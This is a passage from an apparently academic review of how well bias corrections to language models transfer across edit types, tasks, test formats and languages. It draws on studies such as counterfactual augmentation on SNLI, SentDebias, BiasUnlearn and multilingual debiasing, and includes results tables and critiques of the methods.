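N is the normal distribution, I is the identity matrix, σ_r and σ_s set the amount of noise, and μ_r and μ_s set how strongly the features vary with the label. Ordinary training gives weight to both kinds of feature, because both help to predict y. The annotator makes an example's counterpart by shifting x_r by −2yμ_r, to the typical position of the opposite class, and flipping the label. The spurious features don't change, so in the combined data they occur equally often with either label, and training gives them a weight of zero, as the developer intended.

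When the edits change only some of the genuine features, the rest stay the same while the label flips, just as the spurious features do. Training therefore gives both a weight of zero.

Joshi and He also work out when narrow edits do more harm than good. Suppose that the genuine and spurious features are equally strong (‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1), that the noise has a variance of 1, and that a is the share of the squared strength of the genuine features that the edits cover. According to their result, using edited data increases the error on new data if a is below about 0.77. That threshold looks too high. Under the stated assumptions, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is 1/6 without edited data and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with it, so the edits can still do net harm, but only when a is below 0.5.

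The same equations can describe a bias correction. In a hypothetical case, a hiring model uses an applicant's qualifications and two spurious markers of gender, pronouns and first names, each with half the squared strength of the spurious features. The developer swaps the pronouns but leaves the names and labels unchanged. The weight on pronouns falls to zero, but the weight on first names rises by a fifth, from μ/3 to 2μ/5, where μ is the strength of the name marker. This happens because the model now relies on names for information it used to get from pronouns. An audit that varied only pronouns would indicate that the correction had worked completely.

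### Tests on unseen kinds of edit

To test whether real models behave like this, Joshi and He took pairs that crowd workers had written for SNLI, a large inference dataset, and sorted them by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 versions with a single type of edit, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives percent accuracy on each type of edit.

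| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantity words | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps improved accuracy on new word swaps by 4.5 points but reduced it on every other type, by an average of 4.7. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase swaps gave better results on the other types, probably because the category is broad and includes many edits that resemble them. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only five training runs per row, and results varied by up to 5 points between runs.

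Results were more encouraging on a second dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training with word swaps improved accuracy by 11.6 points on new word swaps, by 11.8 on phrase swaps and by nearly 10 on both quantity words and insertions, but by only 1.7 on negation. Training with negation edits improved accuracy by 10.3 points on negation but reduced it by more than 2 points on word swaps and phrase swaps. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in each BoolQ run were edited, compared with half in the SNLI runs. The many unedited examples may have kept the model using features that the edits didn't change, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

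Adding more types of edit helped more than adding more examples. When Joshi and He added one type of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources. Adding more pairs from the same collection helped only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples did better.

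This explains an earlier negative result. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 examples from the same collection, 1,700 of them originals and the rest edits. On MNLI, this model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, though it beat one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The edits helped, but they added little variety because a minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence. The edited collection contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

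Huang and colleagues also found that the edited data worsened one shortcut, the tendency of inference models to treat words such as "not" as a sign of contradiction. Researchers test for this by appending "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which adds a negation without changing the meaning. The model trained on edited pairs did worse on this test than both of the other models. Joshi and He also found a drop on this test, from 57.5 to 49.6 percent, and a similar one on naturally occurring sentences, from 63.3 to 55.7 percent. They traced the problem to the edits, in which negation words appear with contradictions even more often than in the original data. A correction can thus strengthen a bias if the people or programs that write the edited examples repeatedly make the same kind of change.

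### Looser edits

If minimal edits have too little variety, larger rewrites might transfer better. Howard, Singer and colleagues tested this in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), using film reviews and a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Their method first picks out the words that convey the topic, such as "movie" or "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that should contain those words. The new sentence has the same topic as the original but often a different structure.

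They trained RoBERTa on about 8,200 original sentences plus the rewrites and tested it on reviews and posts from other sources. Accuracy on Amazon product reviews rose from 90.4 to 92.2 percent. On Twitter posts it rose from 77.9 to 78.8, which is within the variation between runs, and on Yelp reviews it stayed about the same (94.7 and 94.5). Two automatic methods that make minimal edits reached 90.0 and 90.9 percent on Amazon, and both lowered accuracy on Twitter. The rewrites kept their advantage over those methods when all the training sets were the same size.

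The gains are modest, and looser rewrites are not always better. Minimal edits written by people gave the best result on Twitter, 81.3 percent. When Howard and colleagues dropped the requirement to keep the subject words, performance fell on nearly every test, and among their own rewrites, the ones closer to the original usually worked better on other kinds of text. A rewrite seems to need to change more than one feature while staying close enough to the original for the contrast to be informative. Adding more rewrites again had limited value. Going from 4,732 to 7,489 kept improving accuracy on edited film reviews, but accuracy on Amazon levelled off.

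The labels were also noisy, since only about half of 50 sampled rewrites had actually changed sentiment. The method improved the model anyway, but label noise may do more harm in a bias correction, where a mislabelled pair could teach the model to favour one group.

### Held-out functions, classes and test types

The experiments on edits hold out one kind of wording at a time. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, made the tests less like the training data step by step. They used behavioural test suites, which are collections of short checks on what a model should do. Each check belongs to a function, such as "changing a person's religion should not change the sentiment", and each function belongs to a class, such as fairness, negation or robustness to typos.

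The checks also come in three types. Some compare the model's answer with a correct one. Invariance checks require the answer to stay the same after an edit, as a paired bias audit does. Directional checks require the answer to move in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding a negative phrase should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT models on the suites for three tasks: judging sentiment, recognising when two questions mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a text. They then repeated the training with one function, one whole class or one type of check left out, and tested the model on what they had left out. To make sure that a model could not score well by forgetting its original task, they combined the suite's average pass rate s_T with the score s_iid on ordinary data:

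G = 2 · s_T · s_iid / (s_T + s_iid)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. The table compares no training on the suite, plain fine-tuning on the suite alone, and the method with the best overall average. That method mixes ordinary examples into the fine-tuning and uses stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any one part. Without suite training, all the checks are new to the model, so there is a single baseline.

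| Task and training | Seen functions | New function | New class | New type of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, no suite | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment, suite only | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment, mixed with dropout | 94.8 | 89.6 | 85.8 | 71.9 |
| Same meaning, no suite | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Same meaning, suite only | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| Same meaning, mixed with dropout | 93.3 | 79.2 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
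| Finding answers, no suite | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Finding answers, suite only | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Finding answers, mixed with dropout | 91.0 | 68.6 | 63.4 | 66.1 |

Plain fine-tuning carried over well to new sentiment functions and somewhat less well to new classes. In the task on question meaning, the gain was 18.6 points on seen functions but about 1 point on a new class. In the third task, the model's share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6 to 3.8 percent, although it answered some parts of the suite almost perfectly. Some models in this task had learned to return the first word or a full stop as the answer. Such answers pass an invariance check because they stay the same when the input is edited.

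Mixing in ordinary data prevented the collapse and raised the seen scores further, but it raised the held-out scores much less. Across the three tasks, the method with stronger dropout raised the average score on seen functions from 71.7 to 93.0, a gain of 21.3 points, and the average over the three held-out conditions from 71.7 to 74.6, a gain of 2.9. Without the stronger dropout, the held-out average was 74.1, so most of the held-out gain came from the ordinary data.

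The algorithm mattered more when the developer fine-tuned on the suite alone. Fish, an algorithm that favours weight updates that help with several functions at once, raised the average over all twelve conditions from 56.2 to 78.4, mainly because the answer-finding model no longer collapsed.

A model can satisfy an invariance penalty, which requires that edits not change its answer, by giving nearly everything in a collection the same label. One model trained only on checks without correct answers called 95 percent of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47 percent were. It called 0.3 percent of the suite's own sentences with known answers negative, although 43 percent were. A hiring model that rejected every application resembling the audit's would pass a paired audit in the same way, and it would be hard to catch if its decisions on other applications looked normal.

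Training on one kind of question can also make a model worse at a similar kind it wasn't trained on. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained on only one of these patterns tended to apply its answer to the other, and did worse than a model trained on neither. A bias correction could fail in the same way if group membership is irrelevant to one question but relevant to a similar one.

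### From a corrected model to a new task

In the examples so far, the task stayed the same and only the wording or the type of check changed. Around 2020, developers usually adapted a general model to each new task by fine-tuning it, so one correction to the general model might protect all the classifiers that others later built on it. Two studies of RoBERTa reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether it could.

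Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a correction can survive. They first fine-tuned the model on one dataset with a correction, discarded the final layer that produces the labels, and then fine-tuned the rest on another dataset with no correction. One of their biases concerned hate-speech detectors that flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". To correct it, they added a penalty to the usual loss L_task:

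L = L_task + α Σ φ(w, x)²

The sum runs over the group words w in a text x, φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when w is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training to reduce L makes the model depend less on the group words themselves.

In the simplest test, both halves of the procedure used posts from the social network Gab. The table compares four models on the second half. For template sentences, the gap is the sum of the differences between each group word's false alarm rate and the overall rate. For posts, it is the difference in false alarm rate between posts that mention a group and all posts.

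| Training | Gap on template sentences | Gap on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half only, no correction | 21.5 | 35.6 |
| Both halves, no correction | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| Both halves, correction in the first | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| Second half only, with correction | 4.8 | 18.7 |

Measured against the uncorrected model that also trained on both halves, which is the fairest comparison, the earlier correction closed 43 percent of the gap on template sentences but only 8 percent on actual posts. Correcting the final model directly did much better on both measures. Jin and colleagues also report positive results when the second dataset came from another source or involved another task, though the effects were less stable when one model was corrected for several biases.

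Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found almost no effect. They measured gender bias in RoBERTa by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about 28 occupations. They then reduced it with SentDebias, a method that finds the directions along which gendered words differ inside the model and subtracts them from each word's representation h:

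ĥ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩vⱼ

Each vⱼ is one of the directions, ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ measures how far h extends along it, and γ is normally 1. The model was then fine-tuned to guess a person's occupation from their online biography, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies.

The correction reduced the bias in the pronoun test, but the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Even with γ at 50, the pattern of gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the pattern without correction. The pattern was also similar when Steed and colleagues started the classifier from random weights, with no earlier training on text.

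A regression suggests that the gaps come mainly from the biographies. An occupation with 10 percent more "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data had a 6.5 percent higher ratio of correct guesses for women to correct guesses for men. Reducing the earlier bias by as much as the correction did for nurses changed the ratio by only 0.5 percent. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the gaps remained. So the counts are only a rough sign of what the model learns, which presumably includes how biographies describe men and women in the same job.

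The original model's bias mattered somewhat more in a second task, detecting toxic comments. Adding random noise to the word representations modestly reduced the typical gap between identity terms, but the largest gaps, such as the one for "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues corrected the model while it was learning to classify text, so the correction could change how the whole network uses group words in that kind of task. SentDebias only removed information from word representations, and the later fine-tuning could restore any associations in the biographies. Steed and colleagues consider the earlier result compatible with theirs, since both suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite a bias from earlier training.

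Their measures also matter, because a pronoun's probability in a short sentence and the accuracy of an occupation classifier may reflect different mechanisms. If so, there is no reason to expect a correction for one to affect the other. The positive result is also weaker on actual Gab posts, where the change was small, than on templates. Neither study compares the two kinds of correction on the same later task with the same data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

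### Between likelihood tests

Developers now often give a finished model instructions instead of training a classifier for each task, but bias research still relies heavily on likelihood tests such as StereoSet, which measure only the probabilities of sentences. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on StereoSet and tested them on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a separate collection of 1,508 sentence pairs. CrowS-Pairs is worded differently and groups people by skin colour, where StereoSet groups them by nationality.

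Their method, BiasUnlearn, lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences with the loss

L_forget = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))]

Here π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, E is the average over the stereotyped sentences, σ(z) is again 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how quickly the pressure fades as the sentence becomes less likely. Additional losses train the model on anti-stereotyped sentences and keep its predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. When the score for one kind of bias drops below 50, the method swaps the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences for that bias to guard against over-correction.

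For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models with a version of CDA that uses StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences as the counterfactual data. The ideal score on both tests is 50.

| Model and bias | StereoSet: before | CDA | BiasUnlearn | CrowS-Pairs: before | CDA | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, gender | 69.8 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B, race | 66.3 | 47.2 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 54.1 | 47.2 |
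| Mistral-7B, religion | 57.2 | 45.4 | 51.5 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, gender | 75.3 | 69.1 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, race | 65.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, religion | 64.7 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 74.3 | 51.4 | 52.4 |

The effect of CDA varied widely even within StereoSet. In Llama-3-8B, it lowered the profession score from 68.4 to 50.4 but left the gender score at 69.1. Transfer to CrowS-Pairs also varied. For gender in Mistral-7B, CDA closed 90 percent of the gap on StereoSet but 32 percent on CrowS-Pairs, a transfer ratio of 0.36, while BiasUnlearn closed 93 and 91 percent, a ratio of 0.98. For gender in Llama-3-8B, CDA left a strong stereotype on StereoSet but reversed the bias on CrowS-Pairs. A developer who saw only the StereoSet score would probably train the model further, which could make the reversal worse.

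BiasUnlearn's own StereoSet scores call for some caution. Liu and colleagues used StereoSet's development set as their final test and also describe using "the development set" to decide when to swap the sentences. If the two sets are the same, the method was partly tuned on its test data. The CrowS-Pairs results don't have this problem, although the smaller categories contain so few pairs that a difference of a few points could be chance. These results are good evidence that the correction transfers to new wordings, but they don't show whether it transfers to a new format, because both tests compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences.

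### From likelihoods to answers

Liu and colleagues also added the weight changes learned on the two base models to companies' instruction-tuned versions of those models. The overall StereoSet score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama and from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral, with little change in general ability. They conclude that developers could correct a base model once and expect its fine-tuned descendants to be essentially unbiased. The experiment doesn't test this, because they applied the correction after the instruction training. Steed and colleagues found that training after a correction can bring a bias back.

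The test of a new format used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Each question has an ambiguous version, in which the text doesn't contain the answer, and a version in which it does. A model that names one person in response to the ambiguous version may be relying on a stereotype. BiasUnlearn reduced the instruction-tuned models' bias scores on BBQ, although its training used StereoSet sentences. Most of the bias was in the ambiguous questions. This result is the most direct evidence here that a correction to a language model's weights can carry over from sentence probabilities to answers.

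The test also has less room to detect a change than StereoSet does, because the instruction-tuned models already had low bias scores on BBQ before the correction. Liu and colleagues attribute those scores to better reading of the context and suspect that question-and-answer tests of this kind miss deeper biases. A low BBQ score in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, is similarly limited as evidence of transfer. It describes the finished model on one format, and without a score from before the correction, a reader can't tell whether the correction carried over to these questions or the model already answered them fairly.

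## Other languages

Apart from the gender swaps for Spanish and Hebrew, the language-model corrections described so far used English text, and so did nearly all their tests. A developer would like a correction made in English to work in other languages too. Correcting each language separately takes more computing power and needs datasets that often exist only as translations from English, as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández point out in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024).

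### How a correction could cross languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for every language and represents a sentence and its translation in partly similar ways. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) draws on earlier evidence that some directions in a model's internal space depend on the language and others don't. If the difference between "he" and "she" in English lies along the same direction as the difference between "он" and "она" in Russian, a correction that removes this direction for English also removes it for Russian.

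A simplified model shows how close the match has to be. Let the representation of a sentence in language L be

h = m + b_L + s·v_L

where m is the meaning that all languages share, b_L is an offset for the language, s is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and v_L is the gender direction in that language, with length 1. The two members of a counterfactual pair then differ by 2v_L. A correction built in English subtracts whatever lies along v_EN. In language L, this leaves a difference of length

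2·√(1 − cos²θ)

where θ is the angle between v_L and v_EN. If the directions coincide, nothing remains. If the cosine is 0.9, the correction removes 56 percent of the difference, and if it is 0.5, only 13 percent. The offset b_L cancels out, so a model can keep its languages in separate regions of the space and still share a gender direction.

In real models, gender takes up more than one direction, and fine-tuning changes weights instead of subtracting a direction. Even so, a correction made in English can help in Thai only if it changes something the model also uses for Thai.

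Scarce training data can prevent a correction from carrying over to another language. In a 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, Zhou and Lu found that 45.5 percent of the content was in English, 6.0 percent in Russian, 4.4 percent in Chinese, 0.9 percent in Indonesian and 0.4 percent in Thai. A model trained on little Thai text may connect Thai words only weakly to the concepts it learned from English. It may also appear fair because it understands Thai poorly. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 had a low bias score in Thai, which it doesn't officially support, probably because it couldn't understand the test sentences well enough to prefer one.

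Grammar is another obstacle. In Russian, past-tense verbs agree with the subject's gender, so "I spoke" shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman. English verbs don't mark the speaker's gender, so swapping English pronouns gives the model no examples of this agreement. Zhou and Lu suggest that grammatical gender also makes bias stronger in Russian, but in their data Russian had the highest gender score of the five languages in only two of six models.

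Some stereotypes are also specific to one culture. Zhou and Lu swapped the words "black", "caucasian" and "asian" in their English training data, so the data gives a model no examples of caste. A translated American test would also miss caste bias, both before and after the correction.

### Early tests on multilingual BERT

In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) compared five corrections on multilingual BERT, a small model trained on Wikipedia in many languages. They built each correction in English, French, German or Dutch and tested it in all four. Two of the corrections trained the model further, one with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and the other with stronger dropout. The other three, including SentDebias, which Steed and colleagues also tested, removed directions from the model's representations. One of these, iterative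 nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a classifier to detect the group and removes the directions the classifier used.

The test was CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50. The table gives the average distance from 50, in percentage points, after corrections built in English.

| Test language | Before | SentDebias | INLP | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
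| French | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| German | 9.3 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

SentDebias closed 10 percent of the gap in French, 30 percent in German and 14 percent in Dutch. Across all combinations of languages, it reduced bias by an average of 13 percent, the best result of the five methods. CDA made the scores worse in every language except Dutch.

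All five corrections increased the measured bias in English, which Reusens and colleagues attribute to over-correction. Chance could also explain much of the increase. The researchers had no complete German or Dutch translation of CrowS-Pairs, so they used three samples of 40 pairs, and one changed preference in a sample moves its score by 2.5 points. A model choosing at random would score an average of 6.3 points away from 50 on 40 pairs. The English score was 6.1 points away from 50 before correction, so there may have been no bias to remove. A transfer ratio therefore can't be calculated from this study, and its rankings of the best language for building a correction are also unreliable.

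### Models that write text

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested larger models that people use as chatbots. They began with seven and dropped three that too often failed to continue a text in its own language. Llama 3, for example, stayed in the text's language only 15 percent of the time. That left Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two Aya models designed for multilingual use, each with 8 or 9 billion weights.

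They compared two corrections made in English. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on Panda, a set of about 95,000 sentences in which human annotators had changed a person's gender, race or age. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion. DPO trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. They tested the models on translations of CrowS-Pairs into eight languages, StereoSet into five and BBQ, the multiple-choice test, into three.

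Fine-tuning on Panda reduced bias on all three tests in nearly all cases, in both English and other languages. DPO reduced bias consistently only for the Aya models. The difference may come from the data as much as the algorithm, since ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the DPO set didn't reduce bias effectively either.

Transfer also depended on the kind of bias. In Llama 3.1, the Panda correction reduced gender bias on StereoSet in all six languages. Race bias, which Panda also covers, fell in English, Korean, Turkish and, slightly, Spanish, but not in French or German.

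Whenever a correction transferred, at least one measure of language ability got worse. After training on Panda, the models answered general-knowledge questions less accurately, used a less varied vocabulary and replied in the wrong language more often. DPO made the Aya models less fluent, although it made their vocabulary more varied. Stopping early would probably not avoid the problem, because in Llama 3.1 bias and use of the right language both fell sharply within the first 20 to 30 percent of the Panda training.

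A bias audit can easily miss this damage because CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet don't require the model to write anything. A model's German score can improve while it stops answering German prompts in German. Neplenbroek and colleagues give an example from a related correction for toxicity (insults, slurs and threats). Llama 3.1 had continued a German prompt with toxic text. After training in English, its continuation was harmless but no longer in German.

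They also conclude that the amount of text a model saw in a language during its initial training helps predict transfer. The evidence is fairly good for toxicity. Except in the Aya models, languages with a larger share of Common Crawl benefited more, with absolute rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6. The evidence is weak for bias, where the correlation was statistically significant in only one of six models and had the opposite sign in both versions of Gemma 2. CrowS-Pairs covered too few languages to settle the question, and Common Crawl is only a stand-in for training data that the developers haven't published.

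### Languages with little training data

Zhou and Lu chose XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, because it was strongly biased and much worse in other languages than in English. They applied three corrections using about 514,000 English Wikipedia articles. They then tested the model on 1,042 CrowS-Pairs examples, which they had machine-translated into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai.

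Their measure differs from the usual count of preferences. If S(x) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to sentence x, then

bias score = average of |S(stereotyped) − S(other)| / W

where W is the average size of the model's scores across all the languages. The table gives the percentage by which each correction reduced the bias score.

| Test language | CDA | Dropout | SentDebias |
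|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7 | 9.6 | 22.4 |
| Chinese | 5.3 | 2.7 | 38.0 |
| Russian | 6.3 | 5.0 | 23.9 |
| Indonesian | 5.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |
| Thai | 3.9 | 4.6 | 34.3 |

The transfer ratio ranged from 0.30 in Thai to 0.50 in Russian for CDA, and was above 1 in every language for SentDebias. Zhou and Lu take this as a sign that languages share a bias direction inside the model, which fits the simple model above. CDA may transfer less because it trains the model on English sentences, and some of what it changes is specific to English.

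However, the score counts differences in either direction. A model that strongly favors the stereotype in half the pairs and its opposite in the other half gets the same score as one that always favors the stereotype. SentDebias could therefore lower the score by making the model less sensitive to the swapped words in general, whether or not the model relied on stereotypes.

### A model trained to detect bias

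Hira, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Mind the Gap*, a student workshop paper. They fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained it on data from the translated BBQ questions to classify statements as biased or unbiased. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly after ordinary fine-tuning.

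| Test language | Before | English training | English and Turkish training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.0 | 71.3 | 77.6 |
| Turkish | 36.7 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Dutch | 45.7 | 46.4 | 39.1 |
| Spanish | 50.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Training on English helped in English, perhaps slightly in Turkish, and hardly at all in Dutch or Spanish. The reported breakdown has only 112 to 128 statements per language, which gives each figure a margin of error of around 9 points, so the Turkish change could be due to chance. DPO training on English raised Spanish accuracy only to 57.8 percent and left Dutch at 43.7 percent.

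The paper also claims that adding Turkish to the fine-tuning data improved accuracy by 39.5 points in Turkish and 38.5 in Dutch. These figures contradict its own main results, in which performance in both languages got worse. Its conclusion that multilingual fine-tuning helps consistently is therefore unreliable.

A deeper problem is that Hira and colleagues trained the model only on questions whose text contains the answer, and labelled the correct answer "unbiased" and the wrong person "biased". If a text states that a poor man stole a wallet, the false statement that a rich man stole it is labelled "biased", even though it goes against the stereotype. The model was therefore learning to check statements against a text at least as much as to recognise prejudice. Detecting bias in a statement is also a different task from answering without bias, so these results don't show that an English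 correction to a chatbot's own answers would fail in Dutch.

Corrections may also transfer through the language the model reasons in. After English training, 60 percent of the words in its reasoning on Turkish questions were in another language, usually English. After training on both languages, the share was 84 percent. A model that works out a Turkish answer in English may apply a correction learned in English, but it may also miss meaning that is lost in translation.

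### Why the results differ

Results for how well the same correction transfers vary between studies. SentDebias, built from English text, reduced bias in other languages by 10 to 30 percent in multilingual BERT and by 23 to 38 percent in XLM-RoBERTa. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a reduction of at most 5 percent in Aya Expanse, a newer and much larger model.

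The choice of measure may explain part of this. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped sentence a log probability of −40 and the other sentence −44, and a correction raises the second to −43. Zhou and Lu's measure would show a difference a quarter smaller, but the usual count wouldn't change, because the model still gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. No study applied both measures to the same corrected model, so the effect of the measure can't be separated from the effect of the model.

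Neplenbroek and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the measured effect of a correction depends on the test. With the same models and corrections, bias on StereoSet fell most in English, but bias on BBQ fell more in other languages, especially Dutch and Turkish. The languages in which a model appeared more biased before correction also depended on the test. Llama 3.1 chose the stereotyped sentence in CrowS-Pairs 68 percent of the time in English and 59 percent on average in other languages. On ambiguous BBQ questions, its bias score was 0.038 in English and 0.085 in other languages, where 0 is ideal. Weak command of a language could explain both patterns if it makes the model's sentence preferences more random and makes it more likely to guess when the text doesn't contain the answer.

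Both the correction method and the model affect how well a correction works in other languages. In Zhou and Lu's study, SentDebias transferred fully and CDA only partly, even though the model, languages and measure were the same. DPO with the same small dataset reduced bias reliably in the Aya models but not in the others. A developer therefore can't infer from one of these experiments how well a different correction will work on a different model in Thai.

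### Aligning the languages first

Peng and colleagues blame poor transfer on imperfect alignment between languages. When they plotted Aya Expanse's representations of 100 sentences in four languages, the sentences clustered by language instead of by meaning. They therefore mapped the representations into a common space before correcting them.

To build this space, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The data were about 153,000 sentences from TED talks, each in English, French, German and Dutch. One shared encoder compresses a sentence's representation to 128 numbers, and each language has its own decoder. For a sentence x and its translation y, training minimises

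L = L(x, y) + L(y, x) + L(x) + L(y)

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing each sentence from the other, and the last two are the errors in reconstructing each from itself. The encoder can keep all four errors low only if it gives x and y similar codes. SentDebias or INLP then removes the bias direction from the codes.

The table gives the distance from 50 on the same small CrowS-Pairs samples that Reusens and colleagues used. All corrections were built in English.

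| Test language | Before | SentDebias, original space | SentDebias, common space | INLP, original space | INLP, common space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| French | 16.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| German | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 | 16.7 | 5.8 |

The English corrections closed between 38 and 64 percent of the gap in the other languages in the common space, but had almost no effect in the original space. The improvement appears in all four languages, although they are all European and closely related.

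It's less clear that better alignment caused the improvement. Clusters by language don't show that the bias directions differ, because a constant offset for each language would also produce them. Compressing a representation into 128 numbers also discards information. A model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would choose at random and score about 6 on samples of this size, close to the best results in the table. The main results include no test of fluency or general ability after the correction, so damage to the model could also explain the improvement.

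The translations can also introduce grammatical mismatches that look like bias. One English pair compares "Greg was a successful marijuana entrepreneur" with the same sentence about Cynthia. The German version omits "marijuana" and uses the masculine phrase "ein erfolgreicher Entrepreneur" for both Gregor and Magdalena. A model may score the Gregor sentence higher simply because the masculine noun agrees with a man's name.

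### Training in several languages

A developer can also add more languages to the correction instead of aligning them. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026) tested this on hate-speech detection. They told models to adopt the identity of someone from a particular country and asked whether a social media post was hateful. Naming a country made most models less accurate, and translating the post into that country's language usually reduced accuracy further.

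For the correction, they fine-tuned three models on posts with known labels, using four countries: Afghanistan, Brunei, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. One version kept the posts in English, and the other translated them into Persian, Malay and Arabic. The loss was

L = (1 + α) · L_avg

where L_avg is the average classification loss with and without the country. The penalty α applied when the model was right without the country and wrong with it, or when it gave an invalid answer. Otherwise α was zero.

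The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts hateful and harmless posts equally. A perfect score is 100. The last two columns average over twelve countries, most of which were not in the training data.

| Model and tuning | English post, no country | English post, country | Translated post, country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 74.3 | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1, English | 76.6 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
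| Llama 3.1, several languages | 77.7 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Mistral Nemo, none | 80.6 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral Nemo, English | 81.6 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, several languages | 79.1 | 72.6 | 72.4 |

Llama 3.1 originally lost 14.4 points when a country and its language were combined. English tuning reduced the loss to 4.7 points and multilingual tuning to 3.5, so English tuning alone provided most of the benefit. In Mistral Nemo, multilingual tuning reduced the loss from 8.8 to 6.6 points, but partly because the model got worse on plain English posts. The small Phi 4 barely changed with either kind of tuning.

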